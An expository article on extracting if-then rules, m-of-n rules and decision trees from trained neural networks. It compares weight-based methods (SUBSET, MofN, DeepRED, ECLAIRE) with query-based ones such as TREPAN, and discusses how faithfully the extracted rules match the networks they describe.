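# Extracting Symbolic Rules from Trained Neural Networks, and How Faithful the Rules Are

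## What it means to extract rules from a trained network

Rule extraction derives a symbolic model, such as a list of if-then rules or a decision tree, from a trained neural network. The derived model should behave as the network does, and it is often called a surrogate because it stands in for the network. Researchers have worked on rule extraction since the late 1980s, and their motive has stayed much the same. Networks often predict better than programs that learn rules directly from data, but their outputs come without reasons that a person could check.

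### From weights to rules

A feedforward network is a function. It takes a list of numbers describing a case and returns an output, which in a classification task is a class such as "approve" or "refuse". The work in between falls to simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through an activation function. With the sigmoid, a common choice that squeezes any sum into the range from 0 to 1, a unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

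h = σ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Each layer's outputs are the inputs of the next. The network is trained on examples with known answers. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) describes the usual algorithm, which propagates the error backward through the layers and adjusts the weights to reduce it. This procedure does not favour weights that a reader can interpret.

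Suppose a lender uses a network with a single unit and three yes/no inputs, coded 1 and 0: whether the applicant has a steady job, has missed a payment in the past year, and owns a home. After training, the weights are 3.7, −4.4 and 4.1, the bias is −2.2, and the lender approves an applicant when the weighted sum plus the bias is above zero. Few people could state the lending policy from those four numbers, but checking all eight possible applicants shows that the unit approves anyone who meets at least two of three conditions: a steady job, no missed payment in the past year, and home ownership. This policy can be written in any of the usual symbolic forms.

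- As if-then rules: IF steady job AND no missed payment THEN approve. Two more rules cover the other pairs of conditions, and the lender refuses everyone else.
- As a decision tree, which asks one question at each internal node and follows the branch for the answer: has the applicant missed a payment? If not, a job or a home is enough. If so, the applicant needs both. With one yes/no question per node, the tree has five internal nodes.
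- As an m-of-n rule, a condition that holds when at least m of n listed conditions are true: approve if at least 2 of {steady job, no missed payment, owns a home}.

The m-of-n form suits networks because a unit whose weights are roughly equal in size is, in effect, counting how many conditions are met. It also saves space, since a rule that requires any 5 of 10 conditions would otherwise take 252 separate if-then rules.

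The lender's unit was easy to decode because it was alone and its inputs had names. Adding a hidden layer between input and output removes both advantages. A hidden unit's output has no name, and the weight on it can't be interpreted without knowing what makes the unit respond, which depends on all of its incoming weights at once. Several hidden units may jointly represent one distinction, or one unit may contribute to several. Trying every input is also impractical, since even 64 yes/no inputs allow about 18 quintillion combinations. Ras, van Gerven and Haselager (2018), in *Explanation Methods in Deep Learning*, contrast this with a decision tree, where following the steps of the inference already supplies the explanation.

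### The task, and three ways to judge the result

Most later work follows the formulation Craven and Shavlik gave in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995). Given a trained network and its training data, the task is to produce a description that is "comprehensible, yet classifies instances in the same way as the network". Besides meeting these two requirements, the description should presumably also give correct answers on the task the network was trained for.

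**Fidelity** is the share of inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, on which the surrogate gives the same output as the network. **Accuracy** is the share of inputs on which a model gives the correct answer, whatever the network's output. **Comprehensibility** is how easily a person can follow the surrogate. Craven and Shavlik concede that comprehensibility is hard to measure, so they measure a tree's size instead, by counting its internal nodes and the symbols in its tests. An m-of-n test counts as n symbols. By this measure, the lender's five-question tree has five symbols and the m-of-n version has three.

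The three can pull apart:

- Fidelity departs from accuracy because networks make mistakes, and a surrogate that reproduces a mistake gains fidelity and loses accuracy.
- Accuracy departs from comprehensibility because the right answer may depend on exceptions that a short description leaves out.
- Comprehensibility departs from fidelity because a network's actual behaviour may take a very long list of rules to match.

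Similar accuracy is weak evidence that two models do the same thing, as a case reported by Craven and Shavlik shows. They trained networks to recognise promoters, the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, and extracted decision trees from them. On test examples the networks were 90.6% accurate and the trees 87.6%. The trees' fidelity was lower than their accuracy, since they agreed with the networks on only 85.7% of the examples. That means they disagreed on about 67 of the 468 examples. With two classes, one of the two models must be right whenever they disagree, so the network was right on about 40 of those examples and the tree on about 27.

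*NN2Rules* (2022) converts a network completely into a list of rules. The full list agrees with the network on every input by construction, so it has exactly the same accuracy. A shorter list made from a subset of those rules is easier to read but no longer fully faithful. The first few rules account for most of the fidelity, so a short list can give a rough picture of the network but can't be relied on for the remaining cases.

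The criteria that El Mekkaoui and colleagues list also include consistency, meaning that rules extracted after separate training sessions give the same predictions, and completeness, the share of inputs that the rules cover. Fidelity is the only criterion that compares the surrogate with a particular network, so without it a short, accurate rule set is just another model of the same data.

### The classification of 1995

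Most surveys classify extraction methods using the scheme in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995). The scheme has five dimensions: the form of the rules, their quality, the computation needed to extract them, the method's portability across kinds of network, and its translucency, meaning how far it examines the network's internals. Of these, translucency has remained in the widest use.

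Weight-based extraction, called "decompositional" in the literature, derives rules from the network's units and weights. For each hidden and output unit, the method looks for conditions sufficient to switch that unit on. It then combines these conditions into rules that don't mention the hidden units. For example, if the output unit for approval is on whenever hidden unit 3 is on, and hidden unit 3 is on whenever the applicant has a job and a home, then a job and a home suffice for approval. El Mekkaoui and colleagues note that these methods assume discrete activation values after training. A sigmoid unit that settles at 0.4 is neither on nor off, and rounding its value can make the final rules differ from the network.

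Query-based ("pedagogical") extraction uses only the network's inputs and outputs. The method chooses inputs, records the network's outputs and trains a surrogate on them as it would on any labelled data. In *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks* (1994), Craven and Shavlik argued for treating extraction as a learning problem and reported that their method was more efficient than earlier methods, which searched for rules. The approach has an advantage over ordinary learning because the network can label as many new inputs as the method generates. The same procedure would also work on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weights to read. However, the method learns about the network only at the inputs it tries, and has to generalise to the rest.

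Mixed, or "eclectic", methods use knowledge of the network's architecture or weights to help a symbolic learning algorithm. Such a method might inspect the weights to find which inputs matter, then train a decision tree to predict the network's outputs from those inputs alone. The resulting rules map inputs directly to outputs, with no separate rule set for each hidden unit.

Older papers may use "global" and "local" differently from current work. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) calls methods "global" if they treat the network as a whole and "local" if they work unit by unit. In current usage, a global explanation covers all of a model's behaviour, while a local one covers a single prediction.

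El Mekkaoui and colleagues criticize the scheme for not making clear which technique a method uses, and they add a dimension for that. The scheme is still relevant to fidelity, because a weight-based method has access to the whole function and can in principle account for every input, as *NN2Rules* does, whereas a method that only queries the network needs a further argument about the inputs it never tried.

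### A short history

Rule extraction grew out of expert systems, programs that gave advice by applying rules people had written, and that could justify the advice by listing the rules they had used. A connectionist expert system replaced the written rules with a trained network, so it needed another way to justify its advice. Andrews and colleagues cite a 1988 article titled "Connectionist expert systems", and El Mekkaoui and colleagues date the first extraction method to the same year. Saito and Nakano's system for medical diagnosis is also from 1988. According to Kamruzzaman and Hasan's *Rule Extraction using Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Saito and Nakano treated the network as a black box and observed how its output changed when they changed the inputs.

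Most of the basic ideas followed within a few years. In 1992 researchers were extracting finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states, from recurrent networks, which process sequences. Towell and Shavlik published weight-based algorithms in 1993, one of which groups similar weights to obtain m-of-n rules. Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which learns a decision tree by querying the network, came in 1995, and the 1996 NIPS conference had a workshop on rule extraction. The number of papers then fell. El Mekkaoui and colleagues suggest this was because people had lost interest in neural networks generally, which seems plausible.

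Deep learning revived interest in rule extraction, but its networks were harder to extract rules from. Ras and colleagues point to a 2016 method by Zilke and colleagues that extracts rules for each layer of a deep network and merges them, and to Murdoch and Szlam's 2017 extraction of rules from an LSTM, a kind of recurrent network. *ERIC* (2020) extended rule extraction to convolutional networks, then the standard design for images. Progress has been uneven, and most of the 89 papers that El Mekkaoui and colleagues reviewed in 2023 describe methods suited to shallow networks. By 2026 researchers were decompiling transformers, the architecture behind current language models, into readable programs.

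### Explaining a network or replacing it

People want surrogates for two purposes, and papers on extraction do not always state which one they address. A bank may keep scoring applicants with its network and consult the extracted rules to find out why it refused someone. Or it may score applicants with the rules instead of the network.

If a bank keeps using its network, the extracted rules are claims about how that network decides. Rules that would have approved an applicant whom the network refused cannot explain the refusal. Ras and colleagues call fidelity arguably the most important property of an explanation method because a surrogate with the wrong input-output mapping cannot explain the mapping. It is especially important that the rules reproduce the network's mistakes, since people often ask for an explanation because of a bad decision. By this standard, the promoter trees failed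 on the roughly 27 DNA sequences where they were right and their networks were wrong. Even rules that match the network's outputs may not describe what it responds to. If nearly every homeowner in the data also has a steady job, a rule about homes and a rule about jobs will agree on nearly every applicant, but at most one of them describes what the network responds to.

In the bank that switches its network off, the rules are the decision procedure. They are true of the system in service however little they resemble the old network, and the bank is in much the same position as one that used explicit rules from the start. Those 27 sequences are now a gain, because the bank needs accuracy. Craven and Shavlik found evidence that extracting rules from a network can give more accurate rules than learning them directly from the data. On a heart-disease data set, a standard tree-learning program,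 C4.5, reached 71.0% accuracy when it learned from the data directly, while trees extracted from networks reached 81.8%, not far below the networks' 84.5%.

Fidelity can still matter when the extracted rules replace the network. People often trust a network because of past tests and experience in use, and that evidence applies to the rules only where they agree with the network. A bank that replaces its network with rules therefore needs fidelity unless it tests the rules separately.

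The same score can therefore be good enough for one job and poor for the other. In Craven and Shavlik's experiment on congressional voting records, the extracted trees matched the networks on 95.9% of test examples, which leaves about 18 disagreements among 435 members. As a replacement, the tree is 1.4 percentage points less accurate than the network, and its owner can decide whether readable rules are worth that loss. As an explanation, it is wrong about roughly 18 members, and nothing in the tree shows which ones. An explanation has to match the network on the particular case someone asks about, even if the network is wrong there, while a replacement has to match it wherever the network's record is the reason for trusting the rules. Extraction methods usually report average agreement over a test set, so they still need a way to establish agreement on those particular inputs.

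## Reading rules from weights and hidden units

Weight-based extraction seems like the natural way to get rules that match a network on particular inputs. It works very well for a single unit, but most of the difficulty comes from combining units.

Take a unit with four yes/no inputs, a, b, c and d, whose weights are 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 0.1. The unit is on when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold of 3.5. (A threshold is just a bias with the sign reversed.)

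### Searching for sufficient subsets

Early methods searched for sets of inputs that turn the unit on regardless of the other inputs. A simple version of this subset search tries small sets first:

1. Single inputs: the largest weight is 2.1, so no single input is enough.
2. Pairs: a and b give 4.0, a and c give 4.1, and b and c give 3.9, so each of these pairs becomes a rule. Pairs that include d reach at most 2.2.
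3. Larger sets: every set of three or four inputs contains one of the successful pairs, so the search discards them all as redundant.

The three rules (a AND b, a AND c, b AND c) match the unit's output on all 16 combinations of yes/no inputs, but they may not match it on other input values.

Negative weights need a second search. *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks* (Towell and Shavlik, 1993) describes a version called SUBSET that first finds sufficient sets of positive weights, then looks for negative weights that could cancel them. Suppose d's weight were −2.0. The pair a and b exceeds the threshold by only 0.5, so a true d would switch the unit off, and the rule has to be a AND b AND NOT d. With a, b and c all true, the margin is 2.5, which d can't cancel. The search produces four rules, which together are equivalent to "at least 3 of {a, b, c, not d}".

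Saito and Nakano, Fu, and Gallant all used searches of this general kind, but surveys classify them differently. El Mekkaoui and colleagues list Fu's KT algorithm and Gallant's MACIE as weight-based. In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) classifies the methods of Gallant and of Saito and Nakano as query-based because both methods test combinations of input values against the whole network.

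A unit's n inputs have 2ⁿ subsets, which is 1,024 for 10 inputs and over a million for 20. Heuristics can shorten the search, but the number of rules also grows quickly. A 5-of-10 rule needs 252 conjunctions (rules that join their conditions with AND), one for each way to choose five conditions from ten, and a 10-of-20 rule needs 184,756. Saito and Nakano limited rules to four conditions, and according to Towell and Shavlik they still extracted more than 400 rules for one of a network's 23 outputs. A search with the same limit would find no rules for a 5-of-10 unit, because each rule needs five conditions.

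### Grouping weights into m-of-n rules

Towell and Shavlik noticed that the rules SUBSET found often had an m-of-n pattern hidden in them. Their MofN algorithm looks for the pattern directly, by treating inputs with similar weights as interchangeable. On the four-input unit it goes as follows:

1. **Cluster the weights.** The algorithm merges the closest groups until no two are within 0.25 of each other. This puts a, b and c together and leaves d alone.
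2. **Average each group.** The weights of a, b and c all become 2.0.
3. **Drop groups that can't matter.** The large group can contribute 0, 2, 4 or 6. Adding d's 0.1 never carries the sum past 3.5, so d goes.
4. **Re-fit the biases.** The algorithm freezes the weights and retrains the biases, using a steeper sigmoid so that units behave more like switches. In this case 3.5 can stay.
5. **Extract a rule.** The unit is on if 2.0 × (the number of a, b and c that are true) exceeds 3.5.
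6. **Simplify.** One true input gives 2.0 and two give 4.0, so the rule is 2-of-{a, b, c}.

One rule replaces the three and still agrees with the unit on all 16 inputs. Towell and Shavlik estimate that the method's running time grows roughly with the cube of the number of links per unit, whereas SUBSET's grows exponentially.

Agreement isn't guaranteed, though. Suppose the unit had fifteen inputs like d, each with weight 0.1. If a and all fifteen were true, the sum would be 3.6 and the unit would be on. After averaging, a counts for 2.0, the sum is exactly 3.5, and step 3 drops all fifteen inputs. This error is rare, but Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the differences between rules and networks to the cumulative effect of small weights that the rules leave out. In a second test, step 3 removes any group whose input never changes the unit's state on a training example, so it would drop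 a group that matters only for combinations absent from the training data.

Simplification can also fail to remove the arithmetic. When a unit keeps several groups with different weights, MofN replaces the weighted sum with m-of-n rules only if five or fewer are enough. Otherwise, it leaves the sum in place.

### The 1993 experiments

Towell and Shavlik tested MofN on networks built from existing rules. Their system, KBANN, translates a rule set into a network, so each hidden unit that stands for a conclusion in the original rules has a name before training begins. KBANN gives heavy weights to the links that the rules require and adds other links with light weights, which training can strengthen. Training corrects the rules, and MofN then converts the trained network back into symbolic rules.

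The experiments used two DNA tasks and ten repetitions of tenfold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn, after training on the rest.

- Promoter recognition had 106 sequences, half of them promoters. The initial rules, taken from the biology literature, recognised none of the promoters and so were 50% accurate.
- Splice-junction recognition concerns the boundaries between the stretches of DNA that a cell keeps and those it discards when making a protein. It used 1,000 sequences, and the initial textbook rules were 61% accurate.

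On promoters, the MofN rules were about as accurate as the networks and significantly more accurate than SUBSET's rules or those of three symbolic learning systems. On splice junctions, MofN, the networks and the two symbolic systems that Towell and Shavlik could test were statistically indistinguishable, and SUBSET was much worse. SUBSET averaged 322 rules with 1,582 conditions on the promoter task, while MofN produced nine rules from a promoter network trained on all the examples. Several of the nine still contain weighted sums, and they admit the rules are "somewhat murky", though much easier to follow than a network with 3,000 links.

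They measured fidelity on the training examples:

| Agreement with the network | SUBSET | MofN |
|---|---|---|
| Splice junctions, all examples | 86% | 93% |
| Splice junctions, where the network is wrong | 38% | 31% |
| Promoters, all examples | 87% | 99% |
| Promoters, where the network is wrong | 24% | 10% |

When a promoter network misclassified a training example, the MofN rules usually gave the right answer, so the rules could not explain the error. The networks presumably misclassified few training examples, so this finding may rest on a small number of cases.

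Towell and Shavlik's explanation is that extraction prunes the network and so removes some of its overfitting to accidents of the training data. They tested this on the MONKS problems, an artificial domain with 432 possible examples. The correct rule for the second problem is "exactly two of these six conditions", which takes 15 conjunctions of six conditions each to write out. They gave KBANN deliberately corrupted versions of the correct rules, then measured how much training data the network and each extracted rule set needed to classify all 432 examples correctly. The networks couldn't learn seven corruptions of the second problem at all. In all but one of the remaining cases, MofN needed less data than the network. Whenever the MofN rules were correct and the network wasn't, the network classified its training examples perfectly but misclassified others because of spurious correlations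 among low-weight links. Dropping those links made the rules more accurate than the network but less faithful to it.

Like Towell and Shavlik, I would be cautious about generalising from the DNA results. A protein binds to a promoter when enough of several possible bonds form, which is already close to an m-of-n rule. The method also requires a network built from rules, and most networks are not built that way.

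### Units that are only partly on

All of this treats a hidden unit as either on or off, and that rounding matters once the unit's output feeds another unit.

Suppose the four-input unit uses an ordinary sigmoid, so its output is σ(sum − 3.5). The output is between 0.60 and 0.67 when exactly two of a, b and c are true, and at least 0.92 when all three are. Suppose also that this output feeds a second unit with a weight of 4 and a threshold of 3. Two true inputs give the second unit at most 2.7, which leaves it off, while three give it at least about 3.7, which turns it on. The second unit therefore computes a AND b AND c.

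Unit-by-unit extraction gives a different rule. It describes the first unit as on when 2 of {a, b, c} are true, and the second as on whenever the first is on, because 4 × 1 exceeds 3. Combining the two descriptions gives 2-of-{a, b, c}, which disagrees with the network on 6 of the 16 inputs. Each description looks reasonable on its own, and the error appears only when they are combined.

There are a few ways to respond:

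- **Make the units steeper.** With a slope of 5, the lowest setting MofN uses when it re-fits biases, two true inputs push the first unit's output to at least 0.88. The second unit then switches on, and the extracted rule is correct. But the modified network now gives different answers from the original on those six inputs, so the rule is faithful only to the modified one. Al Iqbal instead recommends training with a very steep sigmoid from the start (a slope above 100), which avoids the mismatch but rules out networks that someone has already trained.
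- **Allow more than two levels.** Kamruzzaman and Hasan prune a network with one hidden layer, cluster each hidden unit's outputs into a small number of values, and write rules in terms of those values. Three levels would be enough in the example: the second unit is on when the first is "high", and the first is high when a, b and c are all true.
- **Track ranges of activation**, as validity interval analysis does, so that no rounding is necessary.

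Depth makes the problem worse because each layer's rules take the previous layer's approximations as their input. If each of five successive translations preserved the right answer 95% of the time, and errors were independent and never cancelled, the final rules would be right about 77% of the time. Real errors aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide to how quickly fidelity could fall.

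### Deep networks: DeepRED and ECLAIRE

Later methods mostly replace the search through weights with decision trees. Al Iqbal's HERETIC runs the training examples through the network, records each unit's inputs and outputs, and fits a tree to them. It then substitutes the hidden units' rules into the output unit's rules until only the original inputs remain, and simplifies the resulting formula. This avoids searching every subset of weights, but the trees learn only from input combinations that the training examples produce.

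DeepRED (Zilke and colleagues, 2016) works on whole layers and uses decision trees to set the cut-off values, so units don't have to be on or off. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) describes how it works backwards from the output. It starts with rules that predict the class from the last hidden layer, such as "IF unit 3 > 0.6 AND unit 7 ≤ 0.2 THEN class A". It then replaces each term, such as "unit 3 > 0.6", with rules over the previous layer, and repeats this until it reaches the inputs.

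The number of rules can grow very quickly at the substitution step. If a rule has three terms and four alternative rules replace each term, substitution produces 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 rules, one for each combination. If each replacement has two terms, the new rules have six terms each, and going back another layer under the same conditions gives 64 × 4⁶ = 262,144 rules before simplification.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues avoid this with a method called ECLAIRE:

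1. For each hidden layer separately, learn rules that predict the network's final class from that layer's activations.
2. Take each rule's whole condition, with all its terms together, and record whether it holds for each training example.
3. Learn a tree that predicts this yes/no record from the original inputs, and convert its "yes" branches into rules for the class.
4. Pool the rules from all layers and let them vote.

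ECLAIRE replaces a whole condition at once, so the numbers of rules add up instead of multiplying, and the running time is polynomial in the amount of data and the size of the network. It also never builds one layer's approximation on another's. But I think this makes the rules less informative about how the network computes its answer, because they don't describe how one layer produces the next.

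The table gives average fidelity and rule counts from their five-fold cross-validation tests. The DeepRED results are for a slightly improved version with a newer tree learner. The "outputs only" column shows a query-based baseline that trains the same kind of tree on the network's outputs without using its hidden layers.

| Task | DeepRED | ECLAIRE | Outputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (synthetic) | 88.1%, 9,150 rules | 91.4%, 87 rules | 53%, 1 rule |
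| Breast cancer, MB-ER | 92.3%, 4,141 rules | 94.7%, 48 rules | 93.0%, 22 rules |
| Breast cancer, MB-HIST | 89.3%, 599 rules | 89.4%, 30 rules | 89.3%, 13 rules |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0%, 5,143 rules | 87.4%, 396 rules | 85.4%, 58 rules |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%, 263 rules | 94.6%, 1,485 rules | 94.1%, 151 rules |
| Letter recognition | 4.1%, 16,203 rules | 55.7%, 1,219 rules | 60.3%, 468 rules |

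ECLAIRE is better than DeepRED. It matched or beat DeepRED's fidelity on every task, usually with far fewer rules, and took about 58 seconds on MAGIC, compared with 708 for DeepRED. Its rule counts are much more stable. DeepRED's count on XOR had a standard deviation of about 16,000, larger than its mean. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues attribute this variation to small differences between trees that multiply at each substitution.

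The comparison with the baseline gives weaker support for weight-based extraction in general. Using the hidden layers helped much only on XOR, where the class depends on whether exactly one of two features is above one half. Neither feature is informative by itself, so a tree that picks one feature at a time has no useful first split, whereas the hidden layers have already combined the two. On the other tasks, ECLAIRE gained at most 2 percentage points over the baseline, with several times as many rules on the largest of those tasks, and it did worse on letter recognition. The MB-HIST scores mean little for any method, because 91.3% of the examples belong to one class. The published figures are also the best that Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues found after tuning a setting separately for each task and method, so a user would probably get somewhat worse results.

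Another option is to build a network whose units are easier to read. *Bern2Edge* (Gamal El-Din, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a smaller "student" network to imitate the original, using activation functions whose curves can have several bends. The method computes the bends directly from the learned coefficients and divides each first-layer unit's response into ranges. A condition in a rule requires a weighted sum of the inputs to lie within one of these ranges. Each rule takes the class that the student predicts for most of the examples it covers, so deeper layers affect the rules only through the student's predictions.

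On MAGIC, *Bern2Edge* produced 44 rules with 84.4% accuracy, while ECLAIRE produced 396 rules with 84.6%. The gain in readability is smaller than these counts suggest, because a single *Bern2Edge* condition can combine three features with different weights, whereas an ECLAIRE condition compares one feature with one cut-off. *Bern2Edge* also sends inputs that match no rule to a separate small tree. Its reported fidelity of 91.8% measures how often the rules agree with the student, so explaining the original network would also require knowing how often the student agrees with that network.

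### Rules over image filters, and what their names mean

Rules about individual pixels, such as "IF pixel 4,012 > 0.3", explain little, so methods for image networks usually base rules on filters instead. A filter in a convolutional network is a small grid of weights that the network applies at every position in an image to produce a map of how strongly each position matches the filter.

*ERIC* reduces each filter's map to a single number, uses a threshold to label the filter on or off, and learns logical rules over these labels. It can do this for several layers, but its rules lose information as it chains more layers together, much as in the two-unit example. NeSyFOLD, which Padalkar, Wang and Gupta introduced in 2023, applies a similar on/off step to the last convolutional layer. It then learns rules that allow exceptions, such as "bathroom if filter 12 is on, unless filter 47 is on".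 In both cases the filters remain neural, and a rule over the last layer doesn't explain anything between the pixels and that layer.

A rule that mentions "filter 12" is hardly more informative than one that mentions a pixel, so the filters need names. With ERIC, a person looks at the images that activate a filter most strongly and chooses a label. NeSyFOLD automates this step using images whose objects people have already outlined and labelled. It checks which objects overlap with the regions where the filter responds and names the filter after the best match. The rule might then become "bathroom if sink, unless bed".

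These names can be wrong in several ways. The images that activate a filter most strongly may show sinks, while any shiny white surface produces a weaker response that still passes the threshold. If nearly all the sinks in the images are next to tiles, the filter may be responding to the tiles. A filter may also have more than one meaning. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) reviews research on transformers, where single neurons often respond to several unrelated concepts because the network represents more features than it has neurons. This research isn't about image filters, but they plausibly mix concepts for the same reason. One approach is to use sparse autoencoders, which the review also describes, to separate the mixed activations into cleaner features before naming them.

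A version of the same problem arises in KBANN, even though its units are named from the start. Towell and Shavlik found that the units usually kept their meanings, but warned that if a network has no unit for a concept the task requires, training will repurpose an existing unit, whose name will then no longer describe what it does.

Fidelity scores can't detect these problems with the labels. The rules' predictions depend only on the filters' on/off values, so swapping the labels "sink" and "bed" throughout a rule set would not change any prediction. To check a label, a person has to test the filter itself, for instance on images of sinks without tiles and tiles without sinks.

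## Learning a decision tree by querying the network

Query-based methods avoid the problem of naming hidden units and filters because they use only the network's inputs and outputs. The best known is Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which grows a decision tree much as C4.5 does but can run the network on new inputs whenever it needs more labelled examples.

Querying the network helps most in the lower part of a tree. An ordinary tree learner divides its training data at every split, so if it starts with 400 examples, after four even splits it must choose each node's next test using only 25. TREPAN adds new examples at each node, so it can base every choice on a thousand or more.

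### How TREPAN grows a tree

Craven and Shavlik call the network the "oracle", because it returns a class for any input. TREPAN begins by replacing the labels of the training examples with the network's outputs, mistakes included. It starts from a single leaf and repeats four steps:

1. Pick the leaf where a split could add the most fidelity.
2. Generate inputs that reach this leaf, and label them by running the network.
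3. Choose a test that separates the classes, and split the leaf in two.
4. Decide whether each new node can remain a leaf or should join the queue for splitting.

TREPAN expands the leaf with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the estimated share of all inputs that arrive at the leaf, and fidelity is the estimated share of those inputs on which the leaf agrees with the network. A leaf with reach 0.5 and fidelity 0.9 scores 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. A leaf with reach 0.1 and fidelity 0.4 scores 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06, so TREPAN expands it first. (Fidelity this low requires at least three classes, since a leaf predicts the most common one.) The score estimates the share of all inputs on which the leaf disagrees with the network. Expanding the leaf can raise the tree's fidelity by at most this amount, and sometimes no available test comes close.

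The generated inputs have to satisfy every test on the path from the root to the leaf. If the path requires "no missed payment" and "owns a home", TREPAN fixes those two values and draws the others at random. An m-of-n test is harder to handle because it can be satisfied in several ways. In Craven's thesis, TREPAN picks conditions at random, favouring the likelier ones, and makes them true until the test holds. This distorts the sample slightly. Suppose the test is "at least 1 of {steady job, owns a home}", and each condition holds independently for half of all applicants. TREPAN makes one condition true and leaves the other to chance, so half of its generated applicants have both, compared with a third of real applicants who pass the test.

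TREPAN also never uses the same feature in two m-of-n tests on one path. Without this restriction, finding an input that satisfies all the tests could be a hard logic problem.

The search for an m-of-n test is a hill climb. It starts from the best single condition, and each move adds one more condition and either keeps m or raises it by one. The lender's network from the introductory example, which approves anyone who meets two of three conditions, shows how this works. Assume that all eight kinds of applicant are equally common, and score each test by information gain, the number of bits by which it reduces uncertainty about the network's output:

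- "No missed payment" gains 0.19 bits.
- "2 of {no missed payment, steady job}" gains 0.31 bits.
- "2 of {no missed payment, steady job, owns a home}" gains 1 bit, which is all there is to gain.

The finished tree has one internal node, compared with five when each node tests one condition. The 1995 version scores tests by gain ratio, a variant of information gain. The thesis version uses information gain itself, keeps two candidates at a time instead of one, and rejects any added condition that doesn't significantly change how the test divides the examples.

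A node stays a leaf if nearly all of its inputs get the same class. TREPAN queries the network until it can conclude, with a probability of error below δ, that the most common class accounts for at least 1 − ε of them. Craven derives the number of inputs required as z²(1 − ε)/ε, where z depends on δ. With ε and δ both at 0.05, z is 1.645, and 52 inputs with the same class are enough. If any input gets a different class, the node joins the queue instead. But if the network gives a different class to only 1% of the inputs at a node, there is a 59% chance that 52 random inputs will include none of them, and the tree will then be wrong about that 1%.

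The user sets a limit on the number of internal nodes. Best-first growth suits this limit because TREPAN uses the permitted nodes where the tree's estimated disagreement with the network is greatest. The thesis version also measures the fidelity of every intermediate tree on held-out data and returns the most faithful one.

### The 1995 and 1996 experiments

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on networks with at most one hidden layer. They limited each tree to 15 internal nodes and considered at least 1,000 instances (training examples plus queries) before choosing each split. The protein-coding task was to recognise the parts of a DNA sequence that encode proteins.

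| Task | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| Promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
| Protein coding | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Voting | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

They measured both accuracy and fidelity on held-out test data, a more demanding check than Towell and Shavlik's, which measured fidelity on training examples. The TREPAN trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four tasks, and the difference was statistically significant on all but promoters. However, the tasks were favourable, since Craven says in his thesis that he chose domains where networks beat tree learners because those are the cases where extraction is worthwhile.

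The protein-coding result is the most impressive for readability. TREPAN's tree had 10 nodes, compared with 155 for C4.5, and only 36 symbols even counting every condition inside its m-of-n tests. But at 92.4% fidelity over 20,000 examples, it disagreed with the networks on about 1,500, and fidelity doesn't measure which was right in those cases.

The 1996 experiments raised the limits to 31 internal nodes and 10,000 instances per decision. Fidelity rose on all four of the original tasks, to 96.0% on heart disease, 89.1% on promoters, 94.1% on protein coding and 96.8% on voting. The promoter trees grew from an average of 23.8 conditions in 1995 to 105.5, but their fidelity rose by only 3.4 percentage points. Craven suggests that the promoter networks give substantial weight to many of their 57 inputs, which a small tree can't imitate. Other settings also changed between the two rounds, so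 the larger limits may not account for the whole gain.

He added two harder tasks. On NETtalk, which concerns the stress pattern of English words, fidelity was 91.0% and kept rising as the trees grew. On diagnosing faults in telephone lines, TREPAN reached 89.3% fidelity to ensembles of 20 networks, and larger trees didn't help much. The telephone result depended on how TREPAN generates its queries.

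### Choosing which inputs to query

An extraction method that can query the network on any input has to choose which inputs to use. Craven concentrates on the regions where real cases are likely to fall. He also considers sampling evenly from the whole input space, which would be reasonable if a tree could match the network everywhere, but a small tree usually can't.

TREPAN does this by modelling each feature separately. It uses the frequencies in the training data for discrete features and a smoothed curve for continuous ones, then draws each value independently. These distributions are called marginals, and sampling from them independently loses any correlation between features. Suppose half of a lender's applicants own homes, and those same applicants are the only ones with steady jobs. For every real applicant, the single test "owns a home?" predicts the network's output perfectly. But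 half of the applicants TREPAN generates have a home without a steady job or a steady job without a home. For them the output depends on missed payments, so TREPAN adds tests for combinations of features that no real applicant has.

Those queries are the only way to find out whether the network responds to jobs, homes or both, since this can't be determined from real applicants' data. But when the tree has a size limit, they reduce its fidelity to the network on real cases.

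Craven measured the effect by changing TREPAN's query method:

- Even sampling over the input space gave considerably worse fidelity on heart disease, NETtalk and telephone faults.
- Using no generated inputs, only relabelled training examples, was worse on heart disease, NETtalk and promoters. It made little difference on protein coding and voting.
- On telephone faults, using no generated inputs raised fidelity from 89.3% to over 95%.

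He attributes the telephone result to known dependencies among that task's features, which the marginals don't capture. TREPAN re-estimates the marginals at a node from the training examples that reach it if a statistical test shows that these marginals differ from those higher in the tree. This is meant to recover some of the correlation, but it made almost no difference in his experiments.

Using real, unlabelled inputs is simpler where they exist, since extraction needs the network's output rather than the correct answer. Craven mentions uncharacterised DNA sequences, recorded robot sensor readings, and simulators as sources, all of which preserve the correlations automatically.

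### Sampling from a mixture of Gaussians

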